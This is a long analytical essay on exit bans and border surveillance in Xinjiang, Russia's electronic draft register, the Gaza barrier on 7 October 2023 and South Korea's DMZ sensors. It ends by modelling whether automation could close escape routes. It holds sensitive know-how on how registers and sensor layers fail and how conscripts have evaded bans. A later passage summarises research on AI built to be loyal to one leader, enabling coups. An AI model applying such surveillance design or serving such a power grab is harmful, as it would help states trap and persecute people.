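In 2017 the police began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. They used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and home visits. Human Rights Watch obtained the system's mobile app and reverse-engineered it with help from a security firm. Its 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes how the app sent officers instructions to investigate people for reasons including foreign contacts, travel abroad and use of foreign messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

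Leaked police bulletins, published in 2019 as the *China Cables*, show that in one week in June 2017 the system listed more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps. Another bulletin dealt with people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign citizenship or applied for documents at Chinese embassies. It ordered border police to arrest them on arrival if officials could not rule out terrorism.

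Another leaked document, the *Karakax List*, records why officials interned people from one county. Some were interned because they had applied for a passport. They may have applied in 2015, when the state was making it easier to apply, and they could not have known that the application would later count against them. Officers could have used a paper application the same way, but they would have had to find it first.

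By 2025 the authorities were letting some Uyghurs go abroad on approved trips. Human Rights Watch reported that those who travelled had to return their passports afterwards and that officials kept family members at home to make sure the travellers came back.

### Passports taken from teachers and officials

Elsewhere in China, many employers keep their staff's passports. Rules from 2003 let the authorities control private travel by officials and others in sensitive posts, and local governments have since extended the practice to teachers, doctors and employees of state companies. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that more schools were collecting teachers' passports and that one district threatened to withhold them for two to five years from teachers who travelled without permission.

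These employees need not appear in any exit-ban database. They have to ask their employer for their passport, so the employer learns about the trip before they reach the airport, much as a Soviet employer learned of an applicant's plans when asked for a workplace reference. The practice also costs the state almost nothing, since a school needs only a locked cupboard and a list of who has handed in a passport.

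### Russia after the departures of 2022

Russia built its system after men fled the draft. In September 2022 President Vladimir Putin announced a "partial mobilisation" for the war in Ukraine, and long queues formed at the borders with Georgia and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan alone recorded about 200,000 Russian arrivals in two weeks, though some travelled on to other countries. Hundreds of thousands of people left Russia that year, according to Ynetnews' *‘A question of survival’* (2026).

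Men who stayed could also avoid the army quite easily. An enlistment officer had to deliver the call-up notice in person, so a man could stay with friends and never receive it. The worst penalty for ignoring a mobilisation notice was a fine of 3,000 roubles, about $50, as the independent Russian news site Meduza explains in *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026). The authorities raised the maximum fine to 30,000 roubles in October 2023.

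In April 2023 Russia passed a law that allowed officials to serve a man with a military call-up notice electronically, without having to find him. *Electronic call-up notices and other amendments to the law on military duty*, by the Moscow law firm Pepeliaev Group, describes how the law was meant to work.

1. The state gathers data on everyone liable for military service in a central register. The sources include the police, courts, tax service, pension fund, hospitals, schools and employers. Nobody has to consent.

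2. An enlistment office issues a call-up notice, which goes into a second register that the recipient can check online.

3. If the office has no record that he received it, the law treats the notice as delivered seven days after it appears in the register. It makes no difference whether he has seen it.

4. The system automatically draws up a ban on leaving Russia, which lasts until he reports to the enlistment office.

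5. If he has still not reported 20 days after the date in the notice and has no valid excuse, the system adds other penalties. He may not drive, take out a loan, register a business, or register property or a vehicle.

6. He can appeal. If he reports to the office, the restrictions should end within a day.

The firm understood the exit ban to begin when the notice was delivered or counted as delivered, which could have left a man a week to leave the country. According to more recent accounts, including *Delivery of conscription summonses* by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), the ban begins on the day the notice enters the register.

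A border officer can enforce an exit ban without access to the full register. Meduza (2024) describes a contract, worth about $462,000, to send a list of banned men from the defence ministry to the border service, which belongs to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The ministry would update the list "periodically", and the border service would confirm that it had applied or lifted each ban.

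### How far the register works

The system took two years to start operating and longer to work reliably. Officials tested it in three regions in late 2024, and most accounts date the full launch to May 2025. By the end of October 2025, a Russian lawyer had recorded electronic notices in 20 regions. The first widely reported case of a man stopped under the system, at a Moscow airport in September 2025, may not have been genuine. The Movement of Conscientious Objectors, a Russian group that advises conscripts, pointed out that his documents did not name the enlistment office responsible.

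At first, many men with a travel ban could still leave. Lawyers told Meduza (*Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system*, 2026) that after bans became common in September 2025, they often heard from more men who had left than men whom border guards had stopped. That began to change in March 2026, when airport refusals went from isolated to weekly. The draft has also run all year since January 2026, and any notice brings a ban, even one that only asks a man to update his personal details.

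The most useful figures come from Idite Lesom ("Get Lost"), a group that helps Russians avoid the army. Between 18 and 31 August 2026, it heard from 73 conscripts who had tried to leave. Fifty succeeded and 23 did not, according to The Moscow Times' *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (2026). These figures don't show what share of banned men the system stops, because some of those who left had no ban in the register, and men who had problems are probably more likely to contact the group than men who left without trouble.

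The law's bans apply to conscripts, men aged 18 to 30 who must do compulsory service. Meduza thinks the authorities clearly intend to use the same measures on reservists if they order another mobilisation. On 1 September 2026 Putin dismissed talk of another mobilisation as "complete nonsense", but many Russians were not reassured. Kovcheg, a group that helps Russians emigrate, received nearly eight times as many requests for help in August as in May, though there were no queues like those of 2022.

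### Wrong names and late corrections

The first reported case of a reservist stopped by a decision of his enlistment office came a few days later. The 24-year-old had obeyed a notice in November 2025 but was listed in the register as having failed to appear. He learned of the mistake when border officers stopped him, according to UNN's *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решениям военкоматов* (2026).

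Some errors seem to arise because offices hold different copies of the data. One conscript checked the register before a flight from Moscow to Yerevan and found no ban, but passport control stopped him. The ban appeared in his online record a few minutes later. In another case, an enlistment office lifted a man's ban, but border officers still saw it two days later and turned him back a second time.

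The authorities have also sent notices to people who should not receive them. In Mediazona's *Summonses are sent out by AI, it can’t see your sex* (2026), a pregnant signals specialist describes being called up for a military training camp, although the law forbids sending women to one. When she rang the enlistment office, an employee told her that an AI sent the notices and could not see her sex. This doesn't prove that the office used AI, because an ordinary program would make the same mistake if nobody had programmed it to exclude women. The office may also have wanted an excuse, since another woman's notice disappeared after she threatened to involve the prosecutor.

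The register can be accurate about other details, including addresses that men never gave the enlistment office. One man from the Murmansk region found that it listed a flat he was renting without official registration in Tatarstan, more than a thousand kilometres away. It also had the real address of another man, who had given it only to a clinic and to police issuing a traffic fine, as Meduza reports in *Russia's military registry now knows where draft-age men actually live* (2026). The address hardly matters for stopping people at the border, though, because travellers have to present themselves to an officer there.

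### The way out through Belarus

Russians can travel to neighbouring Belarus with few or no passport checks, so for years a man under a ban could go to Minsk and fly out from there. That became harder in April 2026. Border guards took a man from St Petersburg off a vehicle when he tried to enter Belarus by road. He then reached Minsk by train without a check, but officers at the airport refused to let him board flights to Georgia and Armenia. Meduza gives his account in *St. Petersburg man barred from leaving Russia after receiving draft notice* (2026).

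Belarus soon confirmed that its officers could see Russian travel bans in a "common database", according to The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* (2026). Idite Lesom later heard from 11 conscripts who had tried to leave through Belarus, four of whom succeeded. Belarus needs only to give its passport officers access to Russia's list, whereas Finland had to catch Soviet fugitives and drive them back to the border.

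The state still controls other borders less reliably. One conscript crossed by land into Kazakhstan in August 2026 although the register showed he was banned from leaving. It isn't clear whether the officer failed to check, had an old list or let him through deliberately. Russia's border with Kazakhstan is about 7,600 kilometres long and mostly unfenced, so a man who avoids the official crossings may not meet an officer, though leaving that way is a crime.

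Russians can also enter Kazakhstan, Armenia and a few other countries with the internal identity document that every adult has. This would limit the effect of a measure under discussion in October 2026. Interior ministry papers suggested that officials could reject passport applications from men of draft age who had no military ID, according to Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026). A man refused a passport could still fly to Yerevan, but would find it harder to travel on to a country that requires one.

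### Who still gets out

Most people who leave China or Russia against the state's wishes go before anyone has put them on a list. A Russian who expects a call-up notice can fly out legally the week before it arrives. Others have a deferment, win an appeal or reach a crossing where the ban has not yet appeared. Idite Lesom says that more than 85,000 people have used its services in four years, but many wanted legal advice or help deserting rather than a way across the border.

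People already under a ban have fewer ways to leave. Lu Siwei, a Chinese human rights lawyer under an exit ban, crossed into Laos in 2023 on his way to join his family in the United States. Police in Laos arrested him and handed him over to China, where a court sentenced him to 11 months in prison in 2025. Also in the summer of 2023, another dissident, Kwon Pyong, rode a jet ski across the Yellow Sea to South Korea. A supporter said that he too had been under an exit ban. The database did stop both men from taking an ordinary flight.

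### Which parts use machine learning

Very little of this requires artificial intelligence. A program that checks a passport number against a list does much the same job as a clerk with a card index, only faster. The table separates steps like this from those that use machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from examples.

| Step | Method |
|---|---|
| Combining Russian hospital, tax and police records | Matching names and identity numbers |
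| Imposing a Russian exit ban after a notice | A fixed legal rule |
| Finding a traveller on a list of exit bans | Matching passport details |
| Flagging people in Xinjiang | Mostly fixed rules, as far as the app shows |
| Comparing a traveller's face with a passport photo at an automatic gate | Machine learning |
| Finding a wanted person on city cameras | Machine learning |

Much of what Human Rights Watch could see of the Xinjiang platform consisted of simple conditions, although Chinese officials promoted it as an advanced use of big data. For example, the platform's app prompted officers to investigate if someone other than the registered owner was driving a car. The researchers examined the app but not the central computers, which may have used some machine learning.

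Facial recognition matters more inside the country than at the border. Meduza's guide *How to avoid military conscription and pressure to sign an army contract* passes on advice to avoid the metro in Moscow, St Petersburg and Nizhny Novgorod, where metro cameras can recognise faces. The technology helps the police find a man who has stopped going home. It adds less at the airport, where travellers hand over a document with their name on it, and is mainly useful there for catching people travelling on somebody else's passport.

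### Compared with a fence

An exit ban can take effect months before a journey, long before the person would reach a border fence. He may give up without leaving home, and the state needs no guards to chase him. North Korea, by contrast, had to put up fences and guard posts along its border with China. Russia's $462,000 contract paid only for linking two agencies, and the registers cost more, but the same link can carry ten names or ten million, so adding another name costs almost nothing.

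Exit bans also make it easier to use emigration as a targeted safety valve. East German officials had to read each application before deciding whether to let someone leave, whereas a government with a good database can let people leave by default and block only those it wants to keep. The people who can still travel also have less reason to object than East Germans did.

However, people who try to leave despite an exit ban often face a weaker threat. Most of the Russians turned back at an airport in 2026 went home, and some tried again by another route, whereas people who failed to cross the Berlin Wall went to prison or died. A state that relies on exit bans therefore has to stop the same person repeatedly, unless it also punishes the attempt, as China did with Lu.

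Databases also change how bribery works. North Korean brokers paid the guards at the river, but a Russian passport officer who lets a banned man through may leave a record of it, which makes the bribe riskier. Bribing someone who can change the data is safer. A doctor who records a false diagnosis or a clerk who enters a deferment can keep a man off the list, and officers at every crossing will then let him through in good faith. Russians were paying for false medical exemptions long before the register existed.

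Errors in a database also differ from holes in a fence, which help anyone who finds them. A missing entry helps only one person, who often doesn't know about it. A false entry can stop someone at every airport in the country, as with the reservist who had done what the state asked. The government may not mind much, since the mistake does it little harm and the person stopped has to prove it.

A database of exit bans works only when people pass through a checkpoint. Most Russians leaving for good use the official crossings because they want to take luggage, enter the next country legally and perhaps come back one day. Someone desperate enough to give all of that up can walk across the steppe into Kazakhstan, unless somebody is watching that part of the border.

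## Gaza and South Korea: borders watched by sensors and remote guns

Israel and South Korea rely on machines to watch a border more than most countries do. South Korea's defences against North Korea mainly keep people out, though they also stop the occasional resident who tries to go north, which South Korean law forbids without permission. Israel built its barrier around Gaza to keep attackers out, but it has also kept Gaza's people in. For years they could leave only with a permit from Israel or through the short border with Egypt, which had also restricted crossings, according to *Israel completes ‘iron wall’ underground Gaza barrier* (2021). Cameras can detect people moving in either direction, so both borders offer evidence of what machines catch and what they miss.

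To stop someone at such a border, a sensor must first detect something, such as a cut cable or a warm shape. A person or a program must then recognize what it is, which can be hard when the image is blurred and most alarms come from animals or the wind. Finally, soldiers or a weapon must respond in time to stop the person. If any of these steps fails, the person gets through.

### The barrier around Gaza

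In December 2021 Israel announced that it had finished a new barrier along 65 kilometres of its border with Gaza. Building it took three and a half years and 140,000 tonnes of iron and steel. Ynet's *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier* describes a fence more than six metres high, hundreds of cameras, radars and other sensors, and a sea barrier with a remote-controlled weapons system. DW's *Israel completes 'iron wall' along Gaza border* (2021) explains that an underground wall, also fitted with sensors, was meant to stop Hamas from tunnelling into Israel.

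The army also had machine guns in armoured towers along the fence. A soldier in a control room aimed each gun through a camera and needed a commander's permission to fire. East Germany's SM-70, by contrast, fired when something moved its wire, without anyone looking at the target first.

The system seems to have worked fairly well against one or two people. In the years before 2023, the army regularly reported catching Gazans who had crossed the fence, many of them unarmed. Those reports leave out anyone it missed.

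### How it failed on 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies attacked under cover of at least 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. About 5,500 attackers entered Israel through 114 breaches, an average of one every 570 metres, according to army findings reported by JNS, a Jewish news agency. Others came by boat and paraglider. Altogether they killed about 1,200 people. The underground wall apparently prevented tunnelling, since the attackers went through the fence above it.

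The cameras and guns depended on a small number of communication towers. The New York Times reported that month that Hamas drones had dropped explosives on the towers and the remote guns, so soldiers in the control rooms lost their view of the fence and the use of their weapons at the same time. However, a source told Israel Hayom (2025) that Hamas's suicide drones did no significant damage to the border defences. The two accounts may concern different aircraft, because a suicide drone crashes into its target, while the small drones in the earlier report dropped explosives and flew on.

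Israel National News reports that the attackers also captured seven women soldiers who watched the screens at the Nahal Oz base. The army's inquiry into that battle recommended more armoured buildings and combat trenches at border outposts, so the base was presumably short of both. Remote control let the observers work away from the fence, but they were still too close to be safe once attackers had crossed it.

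Without the sensors, the defence depended on the few soldiers nearby. It was a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, and a few days earlier the army had moved two commando companies from the Gaza border to the West Bank, probably in part because commanders trusted the barrier. About 120 attackers took over the base at the Erez crossing, and a rescue force arrived only at about 3 p.m., according to Ynet's *No defense plan, and 120 terrorists took over the base*. The army later concluded that the division guarding Gaza had been "effectively defeated for several hours" and that commanders had not understood this at the time, JNS reports.

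Israel also had plenty of warning. In April 2022 it obtained a Hamas plan, which it code-named "Jericho Wall", for an attack on a Saturday or a holiday, when fewer soldiers would be on guard. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's summary, drones and snipers would disable the cameras. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the chief of staff knew nothing about the document. DW reports that military planners expected a ground attack through at most eight points on the border, while Hamas had prepared more than 60. More signs appeared in the hours before the attack, including unusual activity in the air and reports about SIM cards, but nobody connected them.

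More cameras would not have solved this problem, because Israeli intelligence had already detected the preparations. It failed to recognise what they meant, largely because senior officers believed that Hamas did not want a war.

### What the inquiries found

Most of the army's inquiries into single battles have found that it had prepared for a few infiltrators, not an invasion. About 200 attackers came to Kibbutz Mefalsim in three waves, for example, and Ynet's *IDF probe into Oct. 7 attack on Kibbutz Mefalsim* says the forces there were ready only for small infiltrations. In September 2026, a ten-month inquiry reported on the Paga outpost, where 18 people died. Ben Kimon's *IDF probe* (2026) says the soldiers there had never drilled for a large assault, lost their commanders early and fought for hours before help arrived.

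The retired general Roni Numa heads a separate investigation into why the army misread the "Jericho Wall" plan. In July 2026 he said he was shocked to find serious people in intelligence units who thought a speech-to-text program could replace soldiers who understood Arabic. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes him as wanting listeners who know the culture and can interpret what they hear. This broadly fits the other findings, but Numa was speaking at a public event about an unfinished inquiry and did not identify a specific warning that the program had missed.

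The army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others, DW reports. He also published an assessment with a list of corrections, which The Media Line describes in *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7*. But the army was investigating itself, and its inquiries avoided judging the politicians who had decided to contain Hamas rather than fight it. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry in October 2026.

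The soldiers' positions have changed more clearly than the technology has. Israeli troops stayed in roughly half of Gaza under the October 2025 ceasefire, so anyone walking towards the barrier from the Palestinian side would have met soldiers before reaching it.

### South Korea's sensor fence

The border between the two Koreas is about 250 kilometres long and runs through a demilitarised zone (DMZ) four kilometres wide. South Korean troops guard a fence on the southern edge of the zone from a chain of posts called general outposts. The Civilian Control Line, which civilians need permission to cross, is a few kilometres further south.

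In 2015 the army added sensors to the fence, including a fibre-optic mesh that sets off an alarm when somebody cuts or presses it. Cameras and thermal imagers watch the ground on both sides. The defence ministry promoted the system as a way to hold the front with fewer soldiers. But Yang reports in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that every company that bid for the contract failed the tests, and that the military then relaxed its requirements. Between September 2015 and August 2020 the system had 2,749 malfunctions and errors, about three every two days.

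Asia Economy's *Increase in Defectors Calls for Urgent Additional Frontline and Coastal Security Measures* reports that some of the cameras the army bought to watch the sea and rivers had Chinese components and were set to internet addresses in Beijing. Those addresses had earlier been linked to malicious software.

### The sentry gun

South Korea also developed a gun that could in principle have detected, recognised and responded to people by itself. Samsung Techwin, then the defence arm of the Samsung group, unveiled the SGR-A1 in 2006. It combined a machine gun with day and night cameras and target-tracking software, and could challenge an approaching person to give a password. It cost roughly $200,000.

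Accounts disagree about whether the gun could fire on its own. A Samsung engineer told IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but the magazine also described an automatic mode. When the army tried the gun in the DMZ in 2010, the company said the gun could not fire without a person. Both accounts could be true if the army tested it with the automatic mode disabled.

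There is no public evidence that the army ever let the SGR-A1 fire at a person by itself, or that the gun has ever shot anyone. It seems not to have become standard equipment along the border. The record supports only a prototype, a field trial and an unresolved dispute about one of its settings, although the gun is often cited as a working autonomous border weapon.

### Crossings the cameras recorded

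The table compares six cases that the South Korean military or press have described in some detail. "North" and "south" give the person's direction of travel.

| Case | Detection | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, north | Recorded seven times | Guards thought he was floating debris | None |
| November 2020, south | Fence sensors silent | No alarm to interpret | Caught 14 hours after crossing |
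| February 2021, south | Recorded ten times, two alarms | Guards missed the early recordings | Caught after about six hours |
| January 2022, north | Fence alarm, recorded five times | Soldiers found no trace, then misjudged his direction | Too late |
| July 2025, south | Picked up inside the DMZ | Guards followed him | Soldiers met him that night |
| October 2026, towards the fence | Seen on camera | Guards knew there was an intruder | Soldiers lost her; caught about 20 hours later |

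Detection failed in November 2020, when a man who said he was a former gymnast jumped the fence. His weight pressed the fence down, which should have set off the alarm, but loose screws had stopped the sensors from working properly, according to the BBC's *North Korea defectors*. South Korean media said the authorities had him jump several times to check his story. The Korea Times' *Military inspects security posture following North Korean's border crossing* (2020) reports that soldiers caught him 14 hours after he crossed.

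Drains have been another weak point. The man who went north in July 2020 took a taxi to the Han River estuary, squeezed past some old steel bars in a drainage channel and was in the water within half an hour. The military ordered its coastal units to check their drains by the end of August. Six months later, a North Korean swam down the east coast and came ashore through a drain the military did not know about. The military then found that three drains were missing from its list.

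Guards had a much better chance of noticing both men than these gaps suggest. Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea* explains that in July 2020 cameras recorded the man five times and thermal devices twice, but the sentries took him for something drifting in the river. The South Korean military did not find out until eight days later, from North Korean reports. If North Korea had kept quiet, South Korea might never have known that he had left. There may well have been other crossings that neither government mentioned, so nobody can calculate what share of people the system catches.

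The North Korean man who swam ashore in February 2021 passed in front of the coastal cameras five times in about half an hour, and the system sounded two alarms. Cameras at the inland fence recorded him three more times at about 4 a.m., but no alarm sounded. A guard noticed him at 4:16, more than three hours after he had landed, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021).

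If a guard had an independent 50% chance of noticing each of those first eight recordings, the chance of missing all eight would be one in 256. Such a run of misses is more likely if they had a common cause, such as a guard who was not watching the screens or had stopped taking alarms seriously. Adding cameras does not help much if the same inattentive person has to watch all of them.

In January 2022, a man climbed the fence at 6:36 p.m. and set off the alarm. Six soldiers responded, but they found no damage and reported nothing unusual. Their unit then replayed the camera footage but watched the wrong part because the server's clock was about four minutes off. Staff should have synchronised the clocks twice a day, according to Yang's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea*.

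A thermal device detected the man inside the DMZ at 9:17 p.m., when there was still time to stop him, but the battalion commander assumed he was a North Korean coming south. The man crossed into the North at about 10:49 p.m. Shim reports in *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* that the military believes he was the same man who had jumped the fence in November 2020, which would mean he got past the same defences in both directions.

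The system worked in July 2025, when surveillance equipment found a North Korean man near a stream in the DMZ before dawn. He stayed mostly still during the day, and thick forest made him hard to track, but soldiers approached after dark and made contact with him, according to DW. This was an easier test than the earlier northward crossings, because a defector to South Korea has little reason to run from South Korean soldiers once he has met them. Both men who were going north needed to avoid the soldiers altogether, and both got away.

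### Incidents in 2026

On 24 October 2026 a camera near Cheorwon, north-east of Seoul, showed a woman in the restricted area behind the front. The army sent two soldiers, but they lost her when she moved as they tried to identify her from a distance. Further searches failed, and she did not appear on camera again. The next morning she set off an alarm by cutting the fibre-optic mesh on the fence. She had pliers and scissors with her when soldiers caught her there. About 20 hours had passed since the first sighting, according to Kim (2026), in *30대 여성 민통선 넘어 철책 절단...CCTV로 보고도 軍 ‘20시간’ 몰랐다*.

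The Korea Times' *Woman in military custody over unauthorized entry into restricted front-line border area* (2026) reports that she had not got through the fence and that investigators found no sign of espionage. The defence minister and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff admitted to parliament that there had been problems. This time the people watching the cameras spotted her promptly, and the sensors eventually detected her too, but the army sent too few people, or sent them too slowly, to keep up with her as she moved on foot.

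A month later soldiers stopped a North Korean defector heading north about 200 metres from the same stretch of fence, after checkpoints had failed to keep her out of the restricted area. She had already reached a village of about 500 people there, where residents need special permits, and the military did not yet know how she had got in, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korean defector in custody after unauthorized entry* (2026).

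North Koreans also still cross into South Korea. A soldier who crossed in June 2026 was the fourth North Korean to do so in about a year, according to The Korea Times' *1 NK soldier in custody after crossing border into S. Korea* (2026). The South Korean military did not say whether a machine or a person had spotted him.

### How much software may decide

South Korea plans to rely much more on machines, mainly because its supply of young men is shrinking. The number of conscripts could fall from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000 in the coming years, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026). In spring 2026 the defence ministry announced that it would cut the troops at guard posts near the DMZ from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI surveillance, Stars and Stripes (2026) reports. North Korea, by contrast,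 has added thousands of guard huts along its border with China.

The new software is mostly for recognising what cameras record. *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance* reports that in January 2024 the military's procurement agency announced a system that analyses camera images to distinguish people from wild animals, to be installed first at the general outposts. Because such software does not tire during a night shift, it might well have detected the swimmer of 2021 or the man in the river, but it would not have tightened the loose screws on the fence or discovered the missing drains.

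The ministry may also struggle to run it. Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reports that in April 2026 the ministry had only about 1% of the graphics processors it needed for its AI plans and nowhere to put more. It has until 2040 to fix this, so the shortage is more likely to delay the plan than end it.

Some official plans go beyond recognition. A document from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense plans for military AI to recognise things until 2023, also make judgements until 2027, and also make decisions from 2028, a stage it calls full autonomy. However, it puts AI border surveillance in the recognition stage and reserves the decision stage for command systems, including software that helps commanders decide. The ministry's *Defense Innovation 4.0* separately proposes to test and expand unmanned outposts, and to move combat systems from remote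 control to "full automation". Neither document clearly says that software may decide to shoot at somebody crossing the border.

The weapons the army is adding still have human operators. In March 2026 it was planning to rebuild guard posts in the DMZ with drones and remote-controlled weapon stations, according to Asia Economy's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*. The ministry also wants more mobile units that can go wherever an alarm sounds. These units will have to do better than the two soldiers at Cheorwon, with far fewer troops nearby to help search.

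## Whether machines could close the ways out that people have used

People have left closed countries in seven main ways. The table gives examples from the main cases, and a dash means there is little evidence that people left that way.

| Way out | Soviet Union | East Germany | Eritrea | North Korea | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribed or deserting guards | – | Deserters, mostly early on | Both, often | Bribes, until about 2020 | – |
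| Gaps in the barrier | Early frontier, open sea | Berlin until 1961, later tunnels | Most of the land border | Rivers until 2020, rarely the sea | Kazakh steppe, Yellow Sea |
| Forged or false papers | – | Borrowed Western passports | Borrowed travel permits | – | False medical exemptions |
| Travel abroad | Dancers and sailors | Holidays in Hungary | Permit holders who stayed away | Workers sent abroad | How most people leave |
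| Brokers | – | Escape helpers with cars | Smugglers working with officers | Brokers on both banks | – |
| A third country | Finland, on the way to Sweden | Hungary, Czechoslovakia | Ethiopia | China, then Southeast Asia | Laos, Belarus, Kazakhstan |
| Paid or permitted release | Exit visas, mainly for Jews and Germans | Exit permits, prisoner sales | Permits for older or well-connected people | – | Anyone not on a list |

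### What automation would remove

Automation would be most effective against guards who take bribes or run away, because a camera can do neither. The ruler could also keep the guards and film them. Sending the footage to the capital would have much the same effect as North Korea's closely spaced guard huts. A broker could still pay somebody to delete the recording, but he would first have to find that person, who probably works far from the border and has never met a smuggler.

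Gaps in the barrier are harder to close, because guards have to reach a person after detecting him. Machines help mainly by detecting people earlier. Suppose a man walks towards Kazakhstan at 5 kilometres an hour and a Russian patrol can drive at 60. If a drone spots him 5 kilometres from the border, the patrol has an hour to reach him, so one patrol every 120 kilometres would be enough, or 64 for the whole border. If a sensor first detects him 500 metres from the border, the patrol has six minutes, and Russia would need more than 600 patrols. Rivers and forests would raise both numbers, but the roughly tenfold difference is why a state would rather monitor a deep zone than a narrow strip along the border.

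Forged papers are unlikely to remain a good way out. A state that checks its own citizens as they leave already holds their photographs and passport numbers, so a forger has to match a record he cannot see. Genuine papers that contain false information, such as Russia's false medical exemptions, would still work.

Machines can do very little about a traveller who is already abroad and decides to stay. They could help officials choose whom to let out by looking at each applicant's family, savings and messages. But people defect for many reasons, some of which come up only during the trip, so the predictions would often be wrong and some of the people sent abroad would still stay there. Officials would probably go on keeping travellers' relatives at home to deter defection, which needs no software.

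Brokers have to talk to strangers and move money, and software can monitor both. A chatbot could also pose as a broker. The Stasi had to place a human agent among the escape helpers each time it wanted to trap their clients, whereas one program could talk to thousands of potential clients at once. It might not need to catch many people to deter others, since nobody would know which brokers were real.

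Whether people can leave through a third country depends on that country's government. Automation makes it easier for governments to cooperate, as when Belarus gave its passport officers access to Russia's list, but cameras in East Germany could not have kept Hungary's border with Austria closed in 1989.

Paid or permitted release would survive too, because the ruler wants it, but it does nothing for the people he particularly wants to keep.

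### Layers that fail separately or together

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people try to leave in a year, and each has to get past four layers of control: software that reads messages, checkpoints on the roads, sensors at the border, and patrols that respond to alarms. If each layer stops 70% of those who reach it, and the layers fail independently, the share who get past all four is 0.3 to the fourth power, or 0.81%, which is 81 people. If each layer stops 90%, the share falls to 0.01%, or one person.

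Suppose that all the layers fail together 5% of the time, perhaps because of a power cut, a stolen password or a bug in software they share.

| Layers | Fail together | People who get out |
|---|---|---|
| Four, each stopping 70% | Never | 81 |
| Four, each stopping 90% | Never | 1 |
| Four, each stopping 70% | 5% of the time | about 577 |
| Four, each stopping 90% | 5% of the time | about 501 |
| Eight, each stopping 90% | 5% of the time | about 500 |

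Once a single fault can make the layers fail together, improving each layer hardly helps, and adding more helps even less. The ruler has to find and remove whatever the layers share, for example by giving the checkpoints their own power supply and their own copy of the list.

The figure of 500 assumes that people set out at random times. If 2,000 of them knew when the system would be down and waited until then, all 2,000 would get out, along with about 400 of the others. A ruler could also reduce the number of escapes without changing the machines, by frightening people out of trying. If only 100 tried, about five would get out.

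### How many false alarms a regime can afford

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 20 million adults and 2,000 of them are planning to leave illegally. A program that monitors everyone's messages, purchases and movements flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The program catches 1,800 planners, but it also flags 1% of the 19,998,000 innocent people, which is 199,980. Although the program is quite accurate by ordinary standards, planners are so rare that they make up fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags.

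A government that had to prove each case in court could not use such a list. A regime indifferent to wrongful arrest could call in all 201,780 people, about 550 a day, or simply cancel their travel permits. This would take some police time and keep some people from work. It would not weaken deterrence much, because planning to leave would still raise a person's chance of arrest from 1% to 90%. China came close to this in Xinjiang in 2017, when a data system picked out people for mass internment.

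A second check would shrink the list. If another program with the same error rates examines everyone flagged, 1,620 planners and about 2,000 innocent people remain, so nearly half the people on the list are planners. Language models make this second check easy because they can read a whole file or conduct an interview. But these figures hold only if the second program makes different mistakes from the first. If both programs flag people for having a cousin abroad, they will flag the same innocent people.

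Regimes find false alarms harder to tolerate at the fence. A patrol sent to check on a deer can't respond to a person, and guards stop hurrying after many false alarms. A weapon that fires at every alarm avoids wasted patrols, but it also shoots farmers and the state's own soldiers, as East Germany's SM-70 may have done.

### The case for closure

Most ways out depended on someone in the system doing less than the ruler wanted. A guard took a bribe, an officer at a border gate near Sopron chose not to use force, and the guards at Bornholmer Strasse opened the barrier. Automation could take such decisions away from guards and officers.

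*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the general argument, though it is about small groups seizing power and has little to do with borders. Anyone who takes or holds power by force has so far needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials have sometimes stopped a coup by refusing. If AI systems can do those people's work, a leader can manage without their consent. One of the paper's main concerns is that AI built to be loyal to a particular leader could replace a workforce with divided loyalties.

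This argument applies well to borders because guarding one takes so many people. East Germany needed a large border force, and informers among the troops to keep them from leaving. If machines replaced most of the troops, most of the informers would no longer be needed either. The ruler would still depend on the people who run the machines, but he could carefully choose a few hundred of them, pay them well and keep their families close.

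Machines might also detect an escape before it begins. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic warns that powerful AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life. He was writing about surveillance of Americans, but a program with access to every shop's sales records could also have linked the small purchases of cloth used to make the East German balloon.

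*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about public places. He thinks automated monitoring may make some regimes far more stable than earlier ones. The profile also quotes the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who lists lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors among the things that could make totalitarian rule robust.

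In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson suspected that people could evade automatic listening by talking more indirectly, at least while AI was below human level. His argument is much weaker now because current language models are good at understanding hints and euphemisms. People can still leave their phones at home and talk in a field. But a family that plans an escape this way has to do without help from distant relatives, brokers and online maps, so its plan will probably be worse.

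### What could keep a way open

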